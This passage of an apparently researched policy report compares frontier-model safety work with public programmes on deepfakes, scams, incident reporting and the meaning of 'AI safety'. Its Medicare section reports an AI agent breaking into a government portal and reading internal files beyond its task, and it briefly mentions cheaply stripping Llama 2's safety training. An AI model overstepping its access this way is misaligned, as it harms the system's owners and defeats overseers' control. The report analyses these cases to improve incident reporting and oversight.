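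The staff run the clip through several detectors and look for signs such as lips that don't match the words. They also search for the original footage. If they found the industrialist's real interview, they could show that he had been talking about something else, which is much stronger evidence than a detector's score. They consult outside forensic experts on difficult cases. They then reply to the sender and publish reports that other fact-checkers can use. Many of the fakes they have exposed resemble this invented one, with a cloned voice added to real footage of a public figure to sell an investment.

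The base-rate problem is smaller here because people send in clips they already suspect. If half the clips were fake, 95 per cent of the alarms from the detector in the earlier example would be correct. The person who sends a clip may also know where it came from.

The unit can check only what people send it. WhatsApp messages are encrypted, so neither fact-checkers nor Meta can search private chats for copies of a known fake. Recipients have to be suspicious enough to ask about a clip, and then wait for the answer before forwarding it. The unit also works in only four languages, which leaves out many Indians. Meta, which supports the unit, ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 and could withdraw its support in India too.

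### AI content in elections

Researchers found less AI content in the 2024 elections than many people had feared. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, counted 16 viral AI fakes during Britain's general election and 11 during the European and French elections combined, and found no evidence that the fakes had changed a result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election and political misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.

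The evidence from India is similar. Garimella and Chauchard (2024) collected WhatsApp messages from volunteers in Uttar Pradesh in late 2023, before the national election. Only about two dozen of 1,858 viral messages contained AI-made content. Volunteers may have withheld their most extreme messages, but the study covered private groups, which counts of public posts leave out.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive. Campaigns used AI to translate speeches, for example. They argue that people could have made most of the deceptive content cheaply without AI, by editing a video or giving an old photograph a false caption. This is a good argument for programmes that deal with falsehoods however they are made.

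None of these studies measured how fakes changed votes, and a national count of fakes could miss one that mattered in a close local race. The studies also predate the video generators of 2025 and 2026, so they are weak evidence about current elections. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news broadcast showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She won easily, but the same video might have affected the result of a closer contest.

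Deepfakes also make it easier to dismiss genuine evidence. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) ran experiments with more than 15,000 American adults and found that politicians could win back some support by claiming that a true story about a scandal was misinformation. The tactic worked for written reports but not for video, though more convincing fakes might change that. Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026) includes a case in which Chinese police acted against a man who had falsely claimed that a company's real driving video was AI-made.

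AI can also influence people without deceiving them about the source. In the British institute's study of almost 77,000 people, conversations with chatbots could change political opinions. An AI label would do little to prevent this, because the users already know they are talking to an AI.

### Removal and the risk to critics

Indian platforms must now remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order, down from 36. For sensitive complaints, such as those about nudity or impersonation, the limit has fallen from 24 hours to two, according to a minister's statement in Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). Faster removal matters because thousands of people may see and copy a fake within hours.

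But Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, points out that short deadlines leave little time for human review, so platforms may rely on automated systems that also delete satire and political comment. The penalties make this more likely, because a platform can lose its legal protection for leaving unlawful content online but not, JSA notes, for removing content under the rules. A cautious company will therefore delete a doubtful clip of a minister, even if it is obviously a joke.

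The government may also gain more control over platforms. In August, an official told the Hindustan Times that the ministry might make its advisories and guidelines binding on platforms (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026). Officials could then change what platforms must do without going through the usual rule-making process.

Chinese officials have wide discretion over what counts as harmful. *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the regulator penalised accounts for false AI-made stories about the military partly because they "damaged the military's image". The stories may well have been false, but damage to an army's reputation is a dangerous test, since accurate criticism causes it too. *China bans 11 online activities under tighter rules to curb rumours, cyberbullies* (Zheng, 2026) reports that new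 rules for content creators came out as police punished two people for mocking a village official's "gold" earrings. That case did not involve AI, but the authorities that punish online mockery also decide which AI content is unlawful.

In a 2017 joint declaration, free-speech experts from the United Nations and three regional organisations, including Africa's human rights commission, said governments should abolish general bans on vague categories such as "false news". A law against impersonating someone to steal money is much harder to use against a critic than a law against false information about the government.

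Courts can also protect critics. In 2024 the Bombay High Court struck down rules that would have let an Indian government unit decide which online claims about the government were false. India has since allowed only senior officials to order removals and required them to give reasons. Other senior officials review the orders each month. These changes are an improvement, but the reviewers work for the same governments that issue the orders. An independent review, a quick appeal for the person who posted the content and a public list of orders would give critics better protection.

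The deadlines could also depend on the harm. Two hours is reasonable for an intimate image, because delay hurts the victim and the image seldom has political value. For a disputed video of a politician, a platform could add a warning and slow its spread while a court or independent body decides.

### Training people to recognise scams

Some fakes will always get through, so other programmes train the people who might receive them. Scam Ready ASEAN is one of the largest. The ASEAN Foundation, which runs public programmes for the regional body, launched it in Kuala Lumpur on 28 April 2026 with $5 million from Google.org, Google's charitable arm (Malay Mail, 2026). The goal is to reach three million people in two and a half years, at about $1.70 each.

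Most of the three million people will get much less than a course. Alifha (2026), in *How Scam Ready ASEAN is Helping Communities Respond to Online Fraud*, explains that the programme aims to reach them through an online game, Be Scam Ready. Players meet imitations of real scams and get feedback on their choices. The game applies *inoculation theory*, the idea that exposure to a weakened form of a trick helps people resist the real one. The programme will also train 2,000 "master trainers" to teach 550,000 people in their communities, about 275 each. Twenty local organisations are helping to deliver the programme across all 11 member states.

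In November the programme opened an online hub with lessons in ASEAN languages for young people, working adults and older people, according to *Experts push for ‘human-centered solutions’ to make ASEAN scam-ready* (Nuval, 2026). *SCAM READY ASEAN BUILDS A NETWORK OF SCAM PREVENTION ADVOCATES* (Gadgets Magazine, 2026) reports that more than 100 people from banks and partner organisations completed a two-day course in the Philippines in early December. The programme does not appear to have published figures yet on whether its players or trainees lose less money to scams.

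There is some evidence that the game itself works. It used to be called ShieldUp!, as White (2025) mentions in *How we’re strengthening our fight against online scams in APAC*, and Google's researchers tested an earlier version on 3,000 people in India. One group played it for about 15 minutes, another studied ordinary advice about scams, and a third played an unrelated game. The ShieldUp! players became better at recognising scams than either other group, and were still better after 21 days. At first they also became more suspicious of genuine offers, but this had worn off by the end.

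This result from a large randomised trial is promising, but Google designed the game, ran the trial and now funds the programme. The trial also measured answers to a quiz, and a person who passes a quiz may still panic when a caller who sounds like her grandson asks for bail money.

Training people to spot false news has produced mixed results. Guess and colleagues (2020) tested a short list of tips. The tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream news from false news by 26.5 per cent among about 4,900 Americans and by 17.5 per cent among about 3,300 mostly well-educated Indians online. They made no measurable difference among about 3,700 people in a largely rural part of northern India. Scam Ready ASEAN should therefore publish separate results for rural and older people, since the average could look good even if the programme fails those who most need help.

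Alifha cites a survey in which 78 per cent of Southeast Asian adults thought they could recognise scams, though nearly two-thirds had experienced one, and treats this as a sign of misplaced confidence. The figures don't establish that, because someone who gets a scam message and deletes it has both experienced a scam and recognised it. The programme would do better to record how many people lose money, and how much, before and after the training.

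### Getting the money back

People who have lost money to scams need help to recover it, and few get it. Xinhua's *Nearly half of ASEAN scam cases remain unresolved* (2026) reports a survey in six Southeast Asian countries by GSMA, the mobile phone industry's association. About 8 per cent of respondents had fallen for a scam in the past year. Of these, 68 per cent lost money, and 82 per cent of those who lost money recovered none of it. This means that about 45 in every 1,000 respondents lost money and got nothing back. The survey covers all scams, whether or not they involved AI.

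Criminals are also moving towards investment, shopping and job scams, in which victims transfer the money themselves. Banks often refuse to refund these payments because the customer approved them. Since December 2024, Singapore has required banks and phone companies to cover some phishing losses if they neglected certain duties, but the scheme excludes payments that the victim authorised, so it wouldn't have helped the teacher in Chennai.

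Britain's rules are more generous. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to refund victims who were tricked into sending money to another British account, up to £85,000 per claim. Victims don't have to prove who made a fake video used in the scam, or even that AI was involved. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers. The rules don't cover payments abroad, and banks object that refunds make people less careful.

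India relies more on speed. A victim can call a national helpline, 1930, and the authorities then ask the banks to freeze the money before the criminals can withdraw it. The teacher's chances of getting her money back would depend mostly on how soon she realised that the industrialist had never made the offer.

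## How these programmes differ from frontier-model safety work and depend on it

The teacher in Chennai needed her bank to act quickly to get her money back, which no test of the voice-cloning model could have done. The bank, however, had no way to make the model refuse to clone the voice. Preventing this kind of harm takes both public programmes and work on the models, and the two differ in most practical respects.

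| | Frontier-model safety work | Public and community programmes |
|---|---|---|
| What is examined | A model, often before release | A deployed system, with its staff, data and users |
| Harm feared | Severe harm, some of which has not happened yet | Harm that people already suffer, such as discrimination and fraud |
| Evidence used | Tests of capabilities and safeguards | Records of decisions, complaints, interviews, tests from outside |
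| Access to the system | Usually by agreement with the developer | By agreement with the operator, through data requests, or none |
| Computing power | Often a lot | Often an ordinary computer |
| Legal force | Mostly voluntary, but binding in the EU | Varies from strict discrimination law to none |
| Who can fix a fault | The developer | The operator, unless the fault is in the model |

Frontier testers usually examine a model on its own, while auditors need to examine the whole system. Singapore's trial of finished products fell between the two.

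The harms differ in severity more than in subject, and both kinds of work deal with fraud.

A frontier-model tester can repeat an experiment under the same conditions, while an auditor usually has only one set of past decisions, which can't be rerun but which affected real people. Some public programmes use both kinds of evidence, since tests in local languages are also experiments.

Access mostly depends on somebody's permission, though courts and some regulators can insist on it.

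Computing power is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the British institute's simulated network, the median cost was $168, which most universities could afford. But building the network was the expensive part, and a thorough evaluation needs many more attempts. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio on a spreadsheet, but a safety test in ten languages needs powerful machines.

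Which kind of work has stronger legal backing depends on the jurisdiction. In most countries, frontier-model safety is largely voluntary, while many forms of discrimination have been illegal for decades. In the EU, however, the rules for frontier models are already in force, but those for hiring and benefits tools are not yet.

An operator can change its own procedures without asking anyone. But only the developer can remove a fault in a closed model, so everyone else has to work around it.

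A few institutes, including India's and Australia's, do both kinds of work. This could be very useful when a complaint and a test concern the same product. If 50 people told a regulator that a screening tool had rejected them unfairly, the institute could find out whether the fault came from the underlying model, and so whether other products had it too.

### What public programmes need from developers and testers

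Suppose Cambodia's health ministry finds that 36 of 400 answers from a Khmer medical chatbot are unsafe. It can warn clinics not to use the chatbot for drug doses and ask the company that sells it to add a filter. But if the underlying model is closed, the ministry also needs the developer to retrain it, and the developer may not make this a priority because Cambodia is a small market.

The developer can also unintentionally make the ministry's test results out of date. If it updates the model in April, the results from March may no longer apply. The ministry therefore needs notice of major updates and access to the old version for long enough to repeat the test on both.

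Frontier testers can share tools with smaller programmes. The British institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so a small institute doesn't have to write its own. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), an account of a panel in New Delhi in February, mentions a public catalogue of open-source safety tools run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. On the same panel, Sangbu Kim of the World Bank recommended joint red-teaming exercises with large technology companies so that countries with few specialists could learn to defend themselves. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that small states can't dictate the rules for systems built elsewhere, but can turn scientific findings into policy. She compared this to aviation, where authorities decide how far apart aircraft must be only after long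 research and simulation.

This help has limits. Software for testing a chatbot doesn't give an auditor access to a benefits office's records, and a company that trains a government's testers may influence what they look for.

Frontier tests can also give early warning. If the British institute reports that the newest models can break into a hardened network on their own, a hospital should install security updates faster and disconnect old machines before criminals get equally capable models. The hospital can do this without understanding the technical report.

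### What developers need from local users and testers

Developers have the opposite problem, since they can examine the model freely but see little of what happens where it is used. For example, the international network's joint tests needed speakers of Japanese and Telugu to find out how often the AI grader was wrong in those languages.

A developer can do little with a complaint that a chatbot "is bad in Khmer". A useful report contains the exact prompts and answers, the product and its version, the number of attempts, and a local expert's explanation of the danger. Even then, the developer could train the model to handle those prompts without fixing the general weakness.

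The ministry can check for this by sending half of its 400 prompts to the developer and keeping the other half secret. If the unsafe answers were evenly divided, each half would have 18. After the repair, the ministry runs all 400 prompts again. If unsafe answers fall from 18 to 2 in both halves, the model has probably become safer in Khmer. If they fall to 2 in the shared half but only to 16 in the secret half, the developer has mostly trained the model to handle the shared prompts.

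Outside findings have led to repairs in some documented cases. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three products that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three did worst on darker-skinned women. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested newer versions of these products, along with products from two other companies.

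| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, second audit |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit improved a great deal, while the two it hadn't named were still making many mistakes. The audit is a likely explanation for the difference, though five companies are too few to prove it. The auditors had no power over the companies, but they had a precise measurement that anyone could repeat and a finding that embarrassed some very large firms.

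Repairs can be much faster when the developer is already cooperating. In 2025 the American centre for AI standards found two weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed both in one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025). The centre had early access to the product and direct contact with the engineers, which a clinic in Cambodia doesn't have.

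Neither case involved a frontier model that was less safe in a neglected language. Such a fault is harder to repair than a software flaw because the developer has to change how the model behaves in many situations rather than fix a single defect. The repair also requires people who can judge the result.

### How an incident report should travel

Most people who come across a dangerous AI answer do so outside of testing. They need somewhere to report it, and the report has to reach someone who can act. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that harmed people, property or the environment, or could have done. This includes near misses, which is sensible because they can reveal a fault before anyone gets hurt.

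Suppose a nurse in Phnom Penh notices that the chatbot has recommended five times the safe dose of a child's medicine. Her report should go through four stages.

1. *From the nurse to a national authority.* She sends the conversation, the date and the name of the product. She shouldn't need to know which model is inside, and she should be able to write in Khmer and withhold her name from her employer.
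2. *Inside the authority.* Staff check whether the mistake can happen again, tell clinics to stop relying on the chatbot for doses, and find out which model it uses.
3. *From the authority to the developer.* The developer gets the prompts, reproduces the fault, looks for it in other languages and replies by a fixed date. The seller gets the same information, since its own software may be the cause.
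4. *From the authority to other countries.* Laos and Thailand learn that the product has a fault and search their own records for similar cases. The authority later tells them, and the nurse, whether the repair worked.

The last stage can reveal a pattern that no single country would see. If Cambodia, Laos and Thailand each receive two reports of the same chatbot making the same mistake, each country might dismiss its two as accidents, but all six together would be much harder to dismiss. The countries have to describe their cases in a similar way, or nobody will notice that they match.

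The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident. The criteria should help governments identify high-risk systems, understand current and emerging risks, and assess the effects on people and the environment. Countries can use the same approach to reporting and still respond under their own laws. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* introduces the framework with the story of a woman deceived by a scammer posing as the actor Brad Pitt, so the framework is meant for everyday harms as well as failures of frontier models.

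The framework provides a common way to describe incidents but does not oblige anyone to report them. A government still has to decide who must report, who receives the reports and what happens next. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a paper from the American research centre CSET, builds on an earlier proposal to combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. All three would be useful. The nurse would use the citizen route, a hospital could volunteer a near miss, and a developer would have to disclose a serious failure that nobody else had noticed.

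Wei and Heim treat the goal of a reporting system as one of seven design choices, and it affects most of the others. As with access to models, people may be more open with a body that can't fine them. In American aviation, pilots and other staff therefore send confidential safety reports to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. An AI safety institute without regulatory powers could do a similar job. But the nurse also needs someone who can make the seller act, so the institute would have to pass serious cases to a regulator.

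At the panel in New Delhi, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, called transparency and incident reporting the most important thing to build for frontier AI safety. He suggested that the OECD's work could grow into an international incident response centre. Digital Watch lists the centre's legal authority among the questions the panel left open. Without legal authority, the centre could pass on a warning but couldn't require a developer to respond to the nurse's report.

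### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Before breaking into the portal, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute.

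OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the model had read some of the program's internal files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September, he said that no personal information was believed at that stage to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

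| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute have been told | 92 |

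The four-stage route wouldn't have worked here, because Services Australia apparently didn't know it was a victim. OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of agent runs, so the first report had to come from the developer. OpenAI sent it to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours until the daily check.

A better form would have made little difference. The OECD's criteria could have helped Australia describe the breach to other governments afterwards, but most of the delay came before anyone in Australia had anything to describe. The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office, and OpenAI sent its email only after 83 of them.

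A legal deadline could have removed some of the delay. If the law had required OpenAI to report the breach within three days of recording it, Services Australia would have known by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But the deadline wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before that. It could also give companies a reason to search their records slowly, since the three days would start only when they found something. A law would therefore also have to require developers to monitor their agents, including the ones they use only internally.

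*Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. The government's own failings were smaller. The review finds that its procedures work well for malicious attacks but weren't designed to recognise a new kind of incident like this one. Officials weren't sure how new it was, so nobody considered the wider implications early on. The cybersecurity staff handled the email about it as an ordinary report of a software flaw, even though an AI agent had broken into a government system without anyone telling it to.

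The review recommends that the government consider mandatory AI safety reporting with deadlines, covering misaligned behaviour (when a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions) as well as cyber incidents. It also suggests exchanging staff with AI companies and encouraging them to do research in Australia, partly to gain influence over them. The exchanges would give officials direct contacts at the companies, which would be better than a public inbox. Encouraging investment might instead reduce the government's influence, because it may be reluctant to fine a company that it wants to open a laboratory.

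Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable", though he described its direct effects as minor. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. The regulator could impose large penalties on companies that refuse independent checks of their models or don't report cybersecurity incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government is also considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models then cause.

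This would go well beyond the voluntary arrangements in most countries. It would also need skilled staff, and the Australian Computer Society has asked where they would come from. The announced duty to report covers cybersecurity incidents, so unless the final law is broader, a developer that learned of a dangerous medical answer in one of Australia's minority languages might not have to report it.

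OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it accepts that it should have handled its response better and offers to help develop ways for developers and governments to disclose such events. It also told an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

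Other countries have good reason to follow the case. The review mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed comparable incidents outside Australia. Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says the country lacks mandatory incident reporting and controls on models that companies use internally. A similar breach of a British website could therefore have gone unreported for just as long.

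### When nobody can recall the model

A closed model usually runs on computers that its developer controls or can update, so one repair can reach every customer. An open-weight model exists in many copies, and its developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. The developer also has no records of what people do with the old version, so if an open-weight model had broken into the Medicare portal from a private server, there might have been no email about it.

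Open-weight models also make some public programmes less dependent on developers. A university that tests one knows the version won't change halfway through the study. If the Cambodian chatbot used such a model, the seller could retrain it for Khmer without waiting for a developer abroad. The largest models still need expensive hardware, but a group of universities or a regional body could share it.

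The same freedom lets people remove safeguards. *BadLlama* (Gade et al., 2023) reversed the safety training of one version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data is a more durable safeguard. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered out texts on dangerous biology, and its models were much harder to teach the subject afterwards than models with ordinary safeguards. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The tests also used fairly small models, so they are weaker evidence about the largest ones.

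Open-weight models are now close to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that on 3 December the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. With that gap, an ability that first appears in a public closed model in January could be in a downloadable one by April. The estimate comes from general benchmark scores, so the gap could be longer or shorter for hacking or biology.

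A developer's safeguards therefore can't be the only protection. They are still useful because three months gives software companies time to fix flaws and hospitals time to install the updates. After that, protection depends more on measures that work whatever model an attacker uses, such as secure networks, checks on orders of dangerous biological materials, and delays on suspicious bank payments. National and local bodies are responsible for many of these measures, and frontier testers can tell them which AI abilities to prepare for.

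The British committee also wants stronger safeguards before a developer releases a model it can't withdraw. The case for this is good, since a mistake would be permanent. However, a British rule would have little effect on a model that a company in another country puts online for everyone.

### Singapore's proposal at the United Nations

On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked the UN General Assembly to consider rules that would apply across borders. He said countries "must explore all options", including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He invited countries to discuss a treaty but did not present a draft.

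Balakrishnan named three risks: loss of control over autonomous systems, their misuse to create biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and widespread political, social and economic disruption. The minister thought it was too late to halt development, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake. Balakrishnan instead asked for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they go wrong. The minister also wanted every state to have a real say, including those without advanced models or much money.

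A framework convention sets out principles and institutions first and leaves detailed duties for later agreements. This makes it easier to sign, but the later agreements can take a long time. Countries adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, and its first binding emissions targets came into force in 2005. Action on the ozone layer was faster. Countries adopted a convention in 1985, and binding limits were in force by 1989. Few companies made ozone-damaging chemicals, and substitutes were becoming available. Few companies make frontier models either, but there is no substitute that would let them stop competing to build them.

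Balakrishnan also suggested an international institution to set common technical standards, citing the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as examples. IAEA inspectors can count and weigh nuclear material. AI inspectors could check a developer's tests and its large computing centres, but they couldn't track every copy of an open-weight model.

Two days before the speech, another Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, described what countries could agree on sooner. Lee (2026), in *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, reports that Tan wanted them to agree on how to measure dangerous abilities, when a test result should trigger extra safeguards, and how to share information about serious failures. Tan did not expect every country to regulate AI in the same way. Such an agreement would have helped after the Medicare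 breach, when other governments might have wanted to check their own portals, and it wouldn't have to wait for a treaty.

Some governments support going further. Garekar reports that Turkey's president made a similar call for a common legal framework. The European Union and more than 20 countries, including Singapore, signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway that calls for binding international oversight of frontier models. The declaration itself doesn't bind any developer, and a treaty would cover most of the leading developers only if the United States and China took part.

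A treaty would also need people to carry it out in each country. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told the New Delhi panel that standards have no effect unless an agency can enforce them. Such an agency could tell other countries about a breach like the one in Australia. It could also take the nurse's report from Phnom Penh, but only if governments made it responsible for everyday harms too.

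## The case for a narrow and for a broad meaning of AI safety

What people mean by "AI safety" partly determines whether the agency that investigates a breach like Australia's should also take a nurse's report about a child's medicine. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, point out that a field's boundaries influence who works together, which research people take seriously and which experts governments consult. A researcher who studies biased hiring tools might lose a grant or a seat on an official committee because the organisers don't count her subject as safety.

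### The narrow view

People who hold the narrow view use "AI safety" only for work against severe harm from the most capable models. Many of them worry mainly about *existential risk*, the danger that humanity will die out or permanently lose control of its future. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who oppose the narrow view, quote several of its supporters, including Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), who describe the AI safety problem as the possibility that advanced systems "may threaten the survival of the human species" or permanently disempower it.

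The main reason for the narrow view is that the harm it addresses may be irreversible. Nobody could undo an extinction the way a council can repay rent money it wrongly withheld, so the work has to be finished before the danger arrives. Another reason is that few people can test whether a model would deceive its developers, and any who switch to checking benefits software are hard to replace. Supporters can add that discrimination and fraud are already illegal in most countries, with courts and regulators to deal with them.

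Some supporters also rely on a calculation. Suppose one programme would certainly save 500 lives, and another would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, the second programme would save 8,000 lives on average. If the calculation includes a trillion people who might be born later, the average rises to about a million.

But nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk of something that has never happened. If the true change were one in 100 million, the second programme would save an average of only 80 people now alive. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, an AlgorithmWatch position paper by Müller and Spielkamp, calls such estimates "false precision", because the probabilities are experts' personal judgements rather than observed frequencies. It also argues that no sum of future benefits should outweigh a violation of somebody's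 basic rights.

Their criticism works well against tiny probabilities, but many supporters think the danger is much more likely than that. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) mentions a survey of machine-learning researchers in which the median answer was a 5 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. That is still a personal judgement, but at anything near 5 per cent the danger would be urgent even for someone who counts only people alive today.

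*AI safety can't afford a second cause*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, defends a single focus on political grounds. It imagines an astronomer who discovers an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She warns Congress, then posts about zoning reform in her spare time, and people start to wonder how real the asteroid is. The essay accepts that AI safety campaigners need to take positions on computing power, licensing and treaties, but says they should keep quiet about housing or the Middle East, because each unrelated opinion drives away people who might have agreed with them about AI. It argues that climate campaigners started with a universal message but commented on so many other causes that their opponents could dismiss it all as left-wing.

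This is a good argument against unrelated causes, but a chatbot's dangerous medical advice is much closer to AI safety than zoning is to asteroids. The essay's author goes further in replies to readers, contrasting a danger that "might end the world" with deepfakes and other "mundane harms". One reader also expected AI to kill everyone, but thought the most likely route was for AI to first give a few people extreme power over the rest. This reader concluded that the movement should give more attention to power now.

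Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, offers some practical evidence that a narrow message can succeed. Some people had advised the campaign group ControlAI to concentrate on "current issues", but it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers on extinction and superintelligence in little more than a year, and won the support of 112 lawmakers for its campaign on binding regulation. Politicians will evidently listen to this warning, though supporting a campaign is a much smaller commitment than passing a law.

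### The broad view

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or using AI. Their definition covers bias, privacy and misinformation as well as weapons and loss of control. It excludes work on AI that has other aims, such as justice for people whom a system has already harmed. An audit to prevent the council's next mistake would count as AI safety, but a campaign to compensate the honest tenants mostly wouldn't.

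Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the narrow definition fits the field badly. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and methods such as interpretability, which examines how a model works inside, are useful against many kinds of harm. Under the narrow definition, if two teams ran nearly the same experiment, only the one that mentioned future catastrophes would count as doing safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also worry that companies could use a definition limited to future disasters to talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

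In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed published AI safety research. They searched two large academic databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", completing the search on 1 November 2023. This produced 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by tracing citations from 11 influential ones. After checking the titles and abstracts, and then the full texts, they kept 383.

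One review sorted 383 AI safety papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, such as wrongly labelled training examples. Other groups covered poor monitoring, badly specified systems, weak control, unsafe trial and error by learning agents, deliberate attacks, and conditions that change after training. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", included theoretical work on AI that modifies itself or resists correction, and some papers directly about existential risk. About two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested practical fixes, according to *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025).

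The survey is good evidence that researchers were doing a lot of practical safety work that had little to do with extinction. It is weaker evidence about the relative size of each kind of work. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints and the online forums where some communities discuss AI safety. Their search also had no term for fairness or discrimination and excluded papers specific to one application, so many audits of hiring or benefits tools would be missing. The survey supports a broad meaning of AI safety, but mostly because of engineering research rather than the kind of work that public and community programmes do.

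Supporters of the broad view also ask who gets to choose the priorities. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that frameworks such as the EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles are gaining influence without the involvement of most countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. The African Union's strategy, which they offer as a contrast, names four kinds of risk:

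- environmental harm, such as electronic waste and pressure on water supplies
- system-level risks, such as discrimination and poor data protection
- structural risks, such as unemployment and unequal access to AI
- risks to African values, including misinformation and the loss of native knowledge

A definition limited to severe harm from frontier models would leave out most of this list. Segun and colleagues also treat both immediate and remote risks as AI safety. Many of the immediate harms fall on people with little power to avoid them, such as benefits claimants who can't choose another office. These harms can already be measured, and tests of a model alone would miss some of them.

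Supporters of the narrow view may fear that preventing catastrophe would lose its priority in such a broad field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, since funders would judge every project by how much harm it could prevent. They suspect that work on catastrophe would not rank highest. Their opponents expect that it would, and no definition of AI safety can settle that disagreement. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also assume that funders can compare very different harms fairly. If funders can't, they will tend to favour projects with easily measured results, and a separate budget for rare disasters would be a reasonable precaution.

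### Separate specialists who share their tools

A third position is that specialists should stay separate but share methods, incident data and institutions. Weidinger and colleagues (2023), whom Harding and Kirk-Giannini discuss, come close to this position by proposing to borrow from safety engineering, which examines a machine together with the people and organisations around it. They think this could coordinate research on extreme risks with research on social harms. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday". It asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks, and about the connections between them.

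Kasirzadeh prefers a broad meaning of AI safety but makes several proposals that would also suit separate specialists. One is a confidential database of near misses, like aviation's, with a common vocabulary for their causes. Another is to have independent expert bodies audit models, repeat other people's experiments and publish advice. Kasirzadeh also wants public investment in free testing and monitoring tools, which would help small developers and regulators.

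The three positions would divide the work differently in practice.

| Case | Narrow view | Broad view | Separate specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benefits tool wrongly flags honest tenants | A matter for equality and welfare law | AI safety | Auditors investigate and file a report in a common format |
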